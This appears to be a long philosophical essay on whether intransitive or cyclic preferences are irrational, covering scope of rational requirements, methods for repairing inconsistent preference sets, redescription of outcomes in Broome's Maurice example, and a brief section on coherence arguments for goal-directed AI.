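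In *The Property of Rationality*, Fink explains how the difficulty arises for beliefs about what one ought to do. Suppose you always have a reason to do what rationality requires, and rationality requires you to intend to do whatever you believe you ought to do. Then a man who believes he ought to drive drunk has a reason to intend to. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the belief alone gives him the reason. If the requirement has wide scope, he has a reason only to avoid believing that he ought to drive drunk while not intending to.

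Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, thinks the narrow-scope view fails even if we set reasons aside. If someone believes something through wishful thinking, it is implausible that rationality requires her to accept what follows from it. Similarly, if the customer prefers pineapple to mushroom only because he wrongly believes the mushrooms are poisonous, he should correct that belief, not fit his other pizza preferences to the mistaken one. The wide-scope view can therefore allow that a particular preference is at fault, as Hume did for preferences based on false beliefs. Its distinctive claim is that "the problem is in the combination," as Way puts it, so a cycle is irrational even when none of the preferences in it is.

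Niko Kolodny denies that all requirements of rationality have wide scope. He avoids bootstrapping instead by arguing, in *Why be rational?* (2005), that we have no general reason to comply with rational requirements, and that the pressure we feel to comply comes from our own beliefs about what we have reason to do. In *State or process requirements?* (2007), he distinguishes requirements on the attitudes a person has at one time from requirements on how she changes them. He thinks scope makes little difference to the first kind, but that some requirements of the second kind have narrow scope.

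Suppose a woman believes that she ought to exercise but doesn't intend to. She could resolve the conflict by forming the intention or dropping the belief, and a wide-scope requirement permits both. But if she drops the belief only because she isn't going to exercise, she is rationalizing. The philosopher Mark Schroeder objected that the wide-scope view treats rationalizing as no worse than following her conscience.

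Way replies that satisfying wide-scope requirements is only part of being rational. A rational person must also form and drop attitudes on appropriate grounds. For example, someone's prediction that they won't exercise is not an appropriate ground for denying that they should. Way suggests two possible tests of whether a ground is appropriate, and rationalization fails both. The first is that moving from the old attitude to the new one must never lead from a correct attitude to an incorrect one. The second is that the content of the belief, if true, must be a good reason for the change.

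Schroeder further objects that if some other principle forbids the woman to drop her belief, she can comply with every principle only by intending to exercise, which is what the narrow-scope view requires. Way answers that she must not drop the belief for a bad reason but may still drop it for a good one.

This dispute matters less for a cycle of preferences. Intentions normally follow from beliefs about what one ought to do, which is why one way of resolving the woman's conflict seems better than the other. The customer's three preferences are all of the same type, and any two of them support the opposite of the third. Unless he formed one of them on bad grounds, such as a false belief, he has no more reason to revise one than another.

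The choice between wide and narrow scope also doesn't affect whether his cycle is irrational. Broome claims to have proved something stronger, that exactly the same combinations of attitudes are fully rational on either reading. Fink disagrees, because there may be a further requirement not to intend something that you know will give you an attitude rationality requires you not to have. A woman might prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, and intend to undergo hypnosis that will reverse her whole ranking. On the narrow reading, her first two preferences make it irrational for her to prefer c to a, so she may be irrational to intend the hypnosis, but on the wide reading, rationality doesn't forbid any particular preference, so she may be fully rational.

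A moderate Humean can accept either reading of transitivity. Even on the narrow-scope reading, a preference is irrational only given the person's other preferences, so it need not be irrational in someone whose other preferences differ. But the wide-scope reading fits the moderate position better, because it doesn't require a person with two arbitrary preferences to have a particular third.

### Coherence relative to a goal

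The customer's three preferences form a cycle only when taken together. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim doubts that rationality requires all of a person's preferences to fit together. His evidence includes an experiment in which college students compared job offers.

| | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 days |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 days |
| Job C | the student names a figure | 5 days |

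The students first chose between A and B. Later, they named the salary that would make C exactly as good as A. Most chose B over A but then named a salary above $36,500. Suppose a student named $40,000. C is then better than B, because it pays more and has the same vacation. Since A is as good as C, A should also be better than B, but she chose B. Transitivity doesn't determine whether the mistake was in her choice or in the salary she named.

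Psychologists have found such reversals in many settings, and some conclude that people often construct their preferences when they need them, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. In Kim's view, this undermines the demand for a single coherent ranking that covers every decision. Such a ranking would also require people to consider every possible outcome in full detail, which nobody can do. He compares this to asking people to rank dog alarms that are too high-pitched for humans to hear, where it would be silly to insist on transitive rankings. Restricting the demand to relevant outcomes doesn't help much, because almost anything could be relevant to how someone spends a weekend.

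Kim proposes a minimal standard that applies to one decision at a time. Adopting a goal settles which features of the outcomes matter and which outcomes are better. If Steve only cares about getting a cheap meal at lunch, he should prefer cheaper meals. If he wants a quick meal the next day, he should prefer faster ones, and the two rankings needn't agree. Kim then uses this standard to build a fuller account in which people are rational to varying degrees.

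A cycle may contain no mistake by the minimal standard. The pizza customer might choose onion over pineapple for the taste, pineapple over mushroom for the price, and mushroom over onion when he is worried about his breath. Each choice makes sense given its goal, and none of the three goals is to blame for the cycle.

This is a reasonable way to judge choices made on different days. It is less convincing when the customer knows about all the offers in advance, as in Gustafsson's money pump, because he then has to plan for the whole series and all three goals bear on the same decision. He also can't appeal to human limitations, since anyone can keep three slices of pizza in mind.

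### The cheapest repair

If an agent can be more or less coherent, we might blame whichever preference it could give up with the least loss to restore consistency. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, develop methods for finding such repairs. They focus mainly on groups, such as business travelers who want a new airport near the city and residents who want it far away, but the mathematics also applies to one person with several goals.

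The example has five statements about two properties, each with two possible values. For instance, suppose a woman is looking for a home in town or in the country, with a garden or a balcony.

- p1: any home with a garden is better than any home with a balcony.
- p2: in town, a garden is better than a balcony.
- p3: for homes with a balcony, town is better than country.
- p4: country is better than town, other things being equal.
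- p5: a balcony is better than a garden, other things being equal.

The statements are inconsistent because they imply that some homes are better than themselves. Statements p1 and p2 each contradict p5 about gardens, and p3 separately contradicts p4 about where a home with a balcony should be. To become consistent, she must discard either p5 or both p1 and p2, and also either p3 or p4. There are four ways to do this if she discards no more than she has to.

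| Statements discarded | Number of statements | Number of comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| p3, p5 | 2 | 3 |
| p4, p5 | 2 | 4 |
| p1, p2, p3 | 3 | 5 |
| p1, p2, p4 | 3 | 6 |

The last column counts how many of the nine direct comparisons between homes would disappear. For example, p5 produces two comparisons because it ranks a balcony above a garden once for town and once for the country. Discarding p1 and p2 together removes only four, because p2's only comparison is also one of p1's four.

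Rauer and colleagues measure a repair by how many statements it discards and by how many comparisons. The first two repairs tie on statements, but discarding p3 and p5 removes the fewest comparisons. Both of the repairs that discard only two statements discard p5, so p5 seems to be the source of the inconsistency.

But discarding p1, p2 and p3 also works. The woman is left with p4 and p5, so she likes the country and balconies. She ranks a country home with a balcony first and a town home with a garden last, which is consistent.

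The case against p5 depends on how we count. The number of statements counts against p5 only because p2 repeats part of what p1 already implies. If the woman had never stated p2, all four repairs would discard two statements, although her preferences between homes would be the same. The number of comparisons counts against p5 because p1 covers more pairs of homes. p1 ranks every garden above every balcony, even in different places, while p5 compares only homes in the same place. But the number of pairs a preference covers doesn't measure how much she cares about it.

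Suppose she dislikes gardening so much that giving up p5 counts three times as much as giving up any other statement. Discarding p3 and p5 then has a total weight of 4, and discarding p1, p2 and p3 has a total weight of 3, so she keeps p5. If p5 counts only twice as much, all four repairs have a total weight of 3. Rauer and colleagues' general definition allows such weights, but the woman has to supply them to decide which goal to blame, just as she needed weights to combine her goals.

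Even with a fixed measure of a repair's size, the smallest repair may be hard to find. Rauer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for both of their measures. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed repair works and stays within a given size limit, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds the smallest repair in every case. They show that the problem is at least as hard as a well-known one, removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no path leads back to its starting point. If each arrow in such a network comes from a separate preference, the two problems are the same.

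In practice, they avoid this problem by finding some of the cycles, working out how to break those while discarding as little as possible, and repeating until no cycles remain. In their experiments, the repairs that discarded the fewest statements often didn't lose the fewest comparisons, and vice versa. They recommend discarding the fewest statements, which worked reasonably well by both measures.

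A person might also find a compromise that this method excludes. The woman could prefer the country for homes with gardens and the town for homes with balconies, keeping half of p4. Rauer and colleagues let her only keep or discard whole statements, because they want every remaining comparison to follow from something she originally said. This rule makes sense for a group whose members have submitted fixed demands, but one person can often revise a goal without abandoning it.

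### Repairing the ranking itself

In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the writer niplav repairs comparisons directly, without asking which goals they came from. We can draw an agent's preferences as a network, with an arrow from each option to every option it beats. One method looks for the strict rankings that can be reached by adding or removing the fewest arrows.

Consider the pizza customer's cycle. There are six ways to rank three slices. Three of them agree with two of his preferences and reverse the third, which takes two changes: removing an arrow and adding its opposite. The other three rankings reverse two preferences, which takes four changes. The method therefore returns a three-way tie:

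- onion, pineapple, mushroom
- pineapple, mushroom, onion
- mushroom, onion, pineapple

Each slice comes first in one ranking and last in another, and each of the customer's preferences is the culprit in one of them.

The other method, Hodge decomposition, gives each option a score. It chooses the scores so that the differences between them match the strengths of the agent's preferences as closely as possible, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. If the customer's preferences all have strength 1, the scores s should minimize

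(s_onion − s_pineapple − 1)² + (s_pineapple − s_mushroom − 1)² + (s_mushroom − s_onion − 1)².

The three differences between scores always add up to 0 because they go round in a circle. When we expand the squares, the sum therefore equals 3 plus the squares of the three differences. It is smallest when every difference is 0, so all the slices get the same score and the customer becomes indifferent between them.

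The result is more informative if his preferences differ in strength. Suppose he would pay up to 6 cents for onion instead of pineapple, 5 cents for pineapple instead of mushroom, and 1 cent for mushroom instead of onion. The method splits each amount into a part that fits a consistent ranking and a part that is purely cyclic.

| Preference | Strength | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
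| Onion over pineapple | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Pineapple over mushroom | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mushroom over onion | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The scores are 3 for onion, 1 for pineapple and 0 for mushroom. The method reduces all three preferences by the same 4 cents, so in a sense all three are equally to blame, but only the weakest changes direction.

This depends on squaring the errors. If we added the errors without squaring them, the smallest total would be 12 cents, and we could reach it by spreading the 12 cents evenly or by assigning all of it to any one of the three preferences. The customer could then keep his two strongest preferences unchanged, or keep his two weakest and reverse the strongest.

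The two methods also differ in how often they give a single answer and how much computation they need. Finding the rankings with the fewest changes is NP-hard, and there are often many of them. If an agent has no preferences between any of n options, all n! rankings are equally close. niplav checked every possible network of up to five options and found an average of 2.6 closest rankings with three options and 9.4 with five, where fewer than one network in ten had a single closest ranking. These averages include many patterns that real agents are unlikely to have, so they don't measure how confused people's actual preferences are. Hodge decomposition always gives one answer, provided that ties are allowed, and its running time is polynomial in the number of options.

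Either method can change preferences that seemed consistent. A person might rank several kinds of fruit consistently and be inconsistent only when comparing fruit with other food, yet the repair may still reorder the fruit. niplav proves that this is partly unavoidable. For some sets of preferences, a list of rankings that preserved each of the largest consistent parts at least once would have to grow exponentially with the number of options. If the agent prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, the method that makes the fewest changes does preserve that preference.

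Fixing one conflict at a time isn't a reliable alternative. niplav quotes an example from Katja Grace, in which an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

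Neither method works for violations of independence or continuity, which involve gambles. A network of Allais's four lotteries would have only two arrows, from L2 to L1 and from L3 to L4. These form no cycle, so the method of fewest changes would keep both preferences and fill in the missing comparisons. All six rankings it returns would violate independence, because the network doesn't show that the lotteries share some of their prizes.

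Hodge decomposition is hard to apply to Allais's preferences, which no assignment of utilities to amounts of money can fit. If we applied it to the amounts and used the scores as utilities, every gamble would have an expected utility, but the network holds only one number per pair of amounts, so we couldn't enter the inconsistency we want to repair. A list of all the agent's preferences between gambles would contain the inconsistency, but there are uncountably many gambles, and niplav found no method for repairing such a list.

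### What an agent can achieve by reasoning

Even if the customer knew which preference to give up, he might not be able to give it up by reasoning. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, study this problem using Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person forms a new attitude from existing ones by consciously following a rule.

In their model, a person's state of mind is a set C of attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. A reasoning rule consists of a set of premises P and a conclusion c. If C contains every attitude in P, the rule adds c. The person keeps applying her rules until they add nothing new. Dietrich and colleagues ask whether she will then satisfy various requirements of rationality, and they distinguish three types:

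- A closedness requirement demands that if C contains certain attitudes, it also contains a particular further one. Transitivity is an example.
- A consistency requirement forbids C to contain all of certain attitudes together. The ban on cycles is an example.
- A completeness requirement demands that C contain at least one of certain attitudes. The completeness axiom is an example.

A person can satisfy every closedness requirement by reasoning. For each requirement, she needs only a rule with the same premises and conclusion. Following these rules never makes a consistent person inconsistent, because consistent attitudes are part of some fully rational state of mind, and that state already contains every conclusion the rules could add.

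No set of rules can make someone meet a consistency requirement, because rules only add attitudes. If the customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, no amount of reasoning will remove this cycle. From the first two preferences he infers that he prefers onion to mushroom, but he still prefers mushroom to onion. If he continues, he will prefer each slice to both of the others, and even to itself. He then satisfies transitivity, but has contradictory preferences about every pair.

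Dietrich and colleagues describe three indirect ways reasoning could still help. The customer might undermine the grounds for one of his preferences, which then fades. He might form a new attitude that prevents an old one from being renewed. Or a preference he has thought through might displace one he formed automatically. In each case, an automatic process removes the preference. Which one disappears may therefore depend on how he acquired his preferences or how often he thinks about them, rather than on which was at fault.

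The result assumes, as Broome holds, that reasoning can't end in the mere absence of an attitude. Someone who disagrees could give the customer a rule for dropping his preference for mushroom over onion whenever he notices the cycle. That would break the cycle, but the customer would have equally good grounds for a rule that dropped either of the other two preferences. If he followed all three rules, he would lose all three preferences and have gaps in their place.

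Dietrich and colleagues find a similar difficulty in the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two identical bales of hay. Broome thinks the ass could reason correctly to an intention to take either bale, and is free to choose which. But nothing in Dietrich and colleagues' model prevents the ass from forming both intentions, and no further reasoning could then remove one of them.

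Completeness is also hard to achieve. A person could adopt a rule of always preferring a to b, but if she already prefers b to c and c to a, the rule creates a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If each attitude that would satisfy a completeness requirement could conflict with other attitudes that are consistent among themselves, no set of rules can guarantee that she satisfies the requirement without making some consistent people inconsistent.

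They use this result to question a common explanation of why people's choices vary with how a question is framed. Behavioral economists often blame errors of reasoning, assuming that better reasoning would have revealed a stable preference. But a person may have neither a preference between two options nor any attitudes from which she could infer one. An automatic process then determines her choice, which may change when the question does. If that is what happened to the student who compared job offers, neither of her answers was mistaken, because she had no settled preference for them to misrepresent.

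## Whether consistency rules out anything without limits on single preferences

Whether a person's preferences form a cycle depends on how we describe the options. The pizza customer's preferences form a cycle only if an onion slice counts as the same outcome whether the alternative was pineapple or mushroom. If he insists these are two different outcomes, the cycle may disappear. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that moderate Humeans can't stop people from avoiding inconsistency this way, so their demand for consistency doesn't rule anything out.

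### Maurice's holiday

Broome's example is a man named Maurice, a different Maurice from the cautious gambler in Buchak's example. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he doesn't want to be a coward, and he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

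If we write H, R and M for the three holidays, his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, which is a cycle. Maurice replies that we have run two outcomes together. Let H_R be staying at home after turning down Rome, and H_M staying at home after turning down the mountains. Then he prefers

H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M,

and the cycle is gone.

Sometimes this reply is clearly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. These choices look cyclic only if we leave out what the host gets.

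But the same method works even without a good reason, such as politeness, for distinguishing the outcomes. Given any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, we can split A according to what the agent turned down and write A_B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A_C. If we split all three options this way, we get six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so it would never apply to the agent's choices. Filipović's example is an investor named Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about certain pairings. He can escape the cycle by distinguishing Fiat-instead-of-Renault from Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen.

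Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, but his preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering are not transitive.
3. If we describe the outcomes more finely, he doesn't violate transitivity.
4. If every finer description is acceptable, transitivity forbids nothing.
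5. There are two ways to prevent this. Either some descriptions are unacceptable, or rationality sometimes requires indifference between outcomes that differ.
6. A moderate Humean must reject both.
7. Moderate Humeanism therefore collapses into extreme Humeanism.

Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

### Broome's two remedies

The first remedy in step 5 is a principle of individuation, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. If having turned down the mountains isn't a justifier, H_R and H_M are the same outcome, and Maurice's preferences form the original cycle again.

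The second is a rational requirement of indifference. Maurice may distinguish H_R from H_M, but without a justifier he must be indifferent between them. If he is indifferent but keeps his other preferences, he violates transitivity, because H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M requires him to prefer H_R to H_M.

Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition. The second openly limits a single preference by forbidding Maurice to prefer H_R to H_M, whatever else he prefers. The first also limits single preferences, though it may look like a rule about descriptions, because anyone who must treat two outcomes as one can't prefer either to the other. So Broome thinks a Humean has to reject both.

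The remedies don't automatically make Maurice's preferences irrational. Broome counts a difference as a justifier if it affects how good the outcome is, so Maurice has one if staying at home really would be cowardly. Filipović objects that we often can't tell what counts as a justifier until we know which preferences are rational. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having refused to see real ones. If we count feeling silly as a justifier, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred of certain pairings isn't one, but if we don't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

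Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that "makes it rational" is ambiguous. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits the agent's other attitudes; for example, taking the small apple fits the wish to be polite. In a thick sense, the wish to be polite must itself be justified. Only the thick sense limits what someone may want for its own sake. A Humean can therefore accept Broome's principle in the thin sense, but the principle then permits Herb's distinctions as long as he really cares about them.

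### Whether the agent cares about the difference

The philosopher James Dreier tried to save moderate Humeanism in *Rational Preference* (1996) by asking what Maurice actually cares about. Maurice may not have the unusual extra preference that we could attribute to him to make his preferences consistent. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it but didn't care what he had turned down, he is irrational after all.

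Dreier's test involves preferences that Maurice can never act on. He can't choose between H_R and M, because if the mountains are available, staying at home is H_M. But he can imagine being able to refuse the mountains without cowardice, and ask himself whether he would then rather stay at home. Since he prefers H_R to R and R to M, transitivity requires him to answer yes. It also requires him to prefer R to H_M. As Filipović notes, decision theorists already use preferences of this sort. Savage's theory includes acts that have the same outcome whatever happens, which people can seldom choose.

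Dreier's test doesn't refute Broome's claim that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could actually choose between. Dreier can accept this claim and still hold that some people with Maurice's practical preferences are irrational, because their other preferences don't fit with these.

Mamou gives two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She seems rational, yet nothing suggests that she prefers H_R to M, so passing the test isn't necessary for rationality. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she does prefer H_R to M. She passes the test, but her homesickness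 in Rome still explains her cycle, so Mamou thinks passing isn't sufficient either.

These cases show that we can't ask everyone Maurice's question. Mauricette distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome rather than two ways of staying at home. Her preferences are R_M ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R_H, where R_M is Rome instead of the mountains and R_H is Rome instead of home. We should ask her whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates a revision like this and objects that people would have to check a great many impossible choices before they could claim to be rational. But a requirement can apply to people who haven't checked whether they meet it, as the requirement to have consistent beliefs does.

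Filipović objects that Herb passes the test too. Herb could prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen and have all the other preferences that transitivity requires. But in Filipović's story, Herb wants only a higher return, so the pairing can matter to him only if he thinks it affects the return. It doesn't, because a share pays the same whatever else he could have bought. His mistake is a false belief or a poor choice of means, and Hume allowed that reason can correct both. If Herb instead dislikes certain pairings for their own sake, a Humean has to accept his preferences, however strange they are.

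It can also be hard to find out what someone cares about. Baccelli and Mongin think we can learn this from Sen's guest by asking, but that asking is unlikely to help with Allais's preferences. People who defend these preferences by redescription say that winning nothing is worse in L1 than in L3, because with L1 the agent regrets turning down a certain $2,400. The two prizes of $0 are then different outcomes, and the preferences no longer violate independence. Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription mentions regret only where it helps the defence. Someone who takes L2 and draws one of tickets 2–34 misses an extra $100, and she might regret that as well. When they developed the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they could either preserve independence or reproduce Allais's preferences, but not both.

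Philip Pettit, in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), appeals to the properties that make people want things. John might want to go to the cinema because he would enjoy the film, but also not want to go because it would disappoint his mother. Two outcomes then differ if they differ in a property the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds anything to Dreier's view, since such properties are just the agent's reasons for his preferences.

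It does suggest a way to check what Maurice says. Many choices can be cowardly, so if he dislikes cowardice, he should sometimes accept other frightening invitations. Being on offer next to Volkswagen explains little except the choice Herb is trying to defend. This gives us less reason to believe Herb, though it doesn't make him irrational. Pettit himself concluded that decision theory isn't self-sufficient, because it depends on ordinary psychology to settle which outcomes are the same.

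### Taking the description as given

Mamou rejects step 6 for a different reason. Decision theorists assume that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about, as Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome requires. Maurice can say that cowardice matters to him, or that it doesn't, but he can't say both. The axioms apply only once he has decided. Mamou takes moderate Humeanism to be a claim about preferences between outcomes already described, so it neither implies nor rules out limits on how to describe them. Those limits belong to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet developed.

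Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked subjects to choose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. We can call these preferences inconsistent only if we assume that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome to the subjects.

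Mamou is right that the axioms can't choose a description, but this only moves Broome's problem to the choice of description. Filipović points out that Herb can say the pairings are relevant to him. If a theory of representation could forbid him to count something he cares about as relevant, it would limit single preferences just as Broome's remedies do. If it could not, it would only record what he cares about, and we would return to Dreier's view. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at this earlier stage.

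Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory seems to avoid the problem, because the value of an option in it doesn't depend on how finely we describe it. Let C be the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward. The desirability of staying at home is then a weighted average:

Des(H) = P(C | H)·Des(H and C) + P(not C | H)·Des(H and not C).

Suppose staying at home is worth 4 to Maurice if it isn't cowardly and 1 if it is, while Rome is worth 3 and the mountains 2. When the alternative is Rome, the probability that staying home is cowardly is 0, so home is worth 4 and he stays. When the alternative is mountaineering, that probability is 1, so home is worth 1 and he goes to the mountains. Since he also chooses Rome over the mountains, his choices form a cycle although his values never change. But Mamou argues that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether cowardice belongs in the problem.

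Money pumps don't settle the question either. A seller could charge Maurice to swap the mountains for Rome, and then Rome for staying at home. If the seller then offers him the mountains again, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time. Broome thinks this is unfair, because the last offer changes what Maurice already has, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the seller doesn't know anything that Maurice doesn't know.

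If Maurice knows all the offers in advance, even Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump fails. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering holiday. The first offer lets him keep it for a cent and hear no more offers, the second lets him swap it for staying at home, and the third lets him swap it for Rome. If he thinks staying at home would be cowardly in this situation, he refuses the first two offers and goes to Rome. If he doesn't, he refuses the first, accepts the second and stays at home. Either way he gets something he prefers to the mountains and pays nothing. He pays the cent only if he judges staying at home in this situation cowardly when he considers the first offer but not when he considers the second.

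The pump can therefore expose a change in Maurice's description, but it can't establish which description he should use. In an earlier paper, *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), Filipović argues on similar grounds that Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusion or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms. This is too strong if Humeans use the pumps only against people who have settled what they care about.

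### Piper on coherence sets

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper similarly argues that the principle "If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility" is empty. The chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* sets out this principle. Applied to one end at a time, it is true of any action, because we can always say that the agent was pursuing whatever the action achieved. Its defenders can instead apply it to what Piper calls a coherence set, which contains all of an agent's ends, ordered to maximize utility overall. It seems an agent could get this order wrong. For example, a gambling addict might put winning the lottery first and have no resources left for anything else.

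Suppose a man ranks his ends correctly and then pursues one that conflicts with the ranking. If the end is his own, his pursuit of it is evidence that he now ranks it higher. For anyone who infers preferences entirely from choices, that evidence is conclusive, and the man has maximized utility. We also can't always call him irrational for pursuing an end outside the set, because it may be someone else's end, as when wives pursued their husbands' ends despite serious reservations.

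Piper concludes that the principle either is empty or does not apply to every rational agent. Someone may rationally act on an end that he ranks low but still longs for. Insisting that he must really have ranked it higher makes the principle true by definition.

Broome's problem arises when we redescribe the options to fit the agent's choices, and Piper's when we reorder the agent's ends to fit them. Piper's objection is decisive if an agent's ranking consists only of their choices. If it doesn't, a single action is only one piece of evidence about the ranking. A smoker who says for years that his health matters more than cigarettes, and regrets each one, probably hasn't changed his ranking every time he lights up.

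### Utility functions over whole histories

Writers on AI safety have had the same dispute about artificial agents. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates Rohin Shah's argument that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For a creature that just twitches on the ground, this function could assign utility 1 to every complete history of the world in which the creature does exactly what it would in fact do in each situation, and 0 to every other history. The creature's twitching then gets it utility 1 for certain, so it maximizes expected utility.

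Preferences over whole histories take redescription to its limit. A whole history never occurs twice, so no later choice can contradict an earlier one. The pizza customer might want the history in which he changes his order three times and loses a cent. As Grace remarks, an airline hasn't exploited someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she may have wanted to spend time there. Shah concludes that an AI system that maximizes expected utility need not be goal-directed in the ordinary sense of acting similarly across situations and gathering resources. The theorem therefore can't show by itself that advanced AI will be dangerous.

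Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without making any impossible, and that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer could describe it as coherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. The program might want exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep his money, and it weighs these goals differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

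Grace compares two parked cars to show that such inner facts can matter even when behavior is the same. The couple in one car is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once that couple settles the argument.

Grace gives the same answer about machines that Dreier gave about Maurice, and it has the same limits. She accepts that an agent faces no internal pressure to change if it values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and really cares which day it is. She also isn't sure what counts as a preference inside a machine, or whether every incoherent agent should want to reform. She guesses that reform usually produces a less conflicted, and so more goal-directed, version of the original agent, but she doesn't claim that this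 will happen to advanced AI. Her reply also doesn't contradict Shah's logical point, since she agrees that a coherent twitching creature is possible.

### What a moderate Humean can keep

Broome's argument depends most on step 6, together with the assumption in step 5 that there are only two remedies. A moderate Humean can't forbid Maurice to care about cowardice, but she can require that he actually care about it before he uses it to distinguish two outcomes. This third remedy limits no single preference, and transitivity still rules out some combinations of preferences, because a person who doesn't care about a difference can't use it to show that his preferences aren't cyclic.

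The remedy works only if there are facts, besides the choices we are assessing, about what people care about. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, as some economists hold, nothing separates Maurice's preferences from those of someone with the same dispositions who doesn't mind being a coward, and Broome is right. If preferences are judgements that explain choices, moderate Humeanism survives, but we can no longer use it to condemn a pattern of choices without knowing the reasons behind it. Reading transitivity as a wide-scope requirement doesn't change this, because we still have to know whether the person has the forbidden combination. If Herb sincerely cares about the pairings, a critic would need limits on single goals to condemn him, and some philosophers defend such limits on other grounds.

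Filipović prefers to give up the finer descriptions. He would distinguish outcomes only by what people can choose or exchange regardless of the alternatives, so $100 stolen still differs from $100 received as a gift, but H_R and H_M are the same. He then accepts that Maurice is rational and that transitivity isn't a universal requirement. If all three holidays are acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one on offer and avoid cycling among them. This fits our sympathy for Maurice, but it gives up the general claim that cyclic preferences are irrational, which is what distinguished moderate Humeans.

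The third remedy still lets Humeans criticize some ways of combining terminal goals. The woman who follows the majority of her goals can't escape her cycle by distinguishing a year at sea chosen over the research station from a year at sea chosen over her home town, unless she also cares about what she turned down. She wants only knowledge, friendship and adventure, and what she turned down doesn't change how much of each a year offers her.

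## Whether consistent goals can still be irrational

Herb's feelings about certain pairings of shares seem strange even if they are sincere and fit all his other preferences. A critic who calls them irrational needs an objection other than inconsistency. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) looks for one by imagining a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his experiences.

Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one the day after. He isn't mistaken about any facts. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will feel it, and that Tuesdays are just a calendar convention. Parfit calls this pattern Future-Tuesday-Indifference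 and thinks it is irrational.

### How the man undoes his own plans

Suppose the man ranks prospects by their expected amount of pain, leaving out any pain on a future Tuesday. On Monday, he gives Wednesday's pain full weight and Tuesday's none. He is ranking prospects by expected utility, so his ranking satisfies all four axioms. On Tuesday, he gives that day's pain full weight too. His new ranking still satisfies the axioms, but it differs from Monday's.

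Suppose his operation is booked for Wednesday, when it will cause 2 units of pain. On Tuesday it would cause 10. The clinic lets him change the date as often as he likes, but each change gives him 1 unit of headache pain on Thursday.

| Outcome | Pain he counts on Monday | Pain he counts on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Operation on Wednesday, no headache | 2 | 2 |
| Operation on Tuesday, one headache | 1 | 11 |
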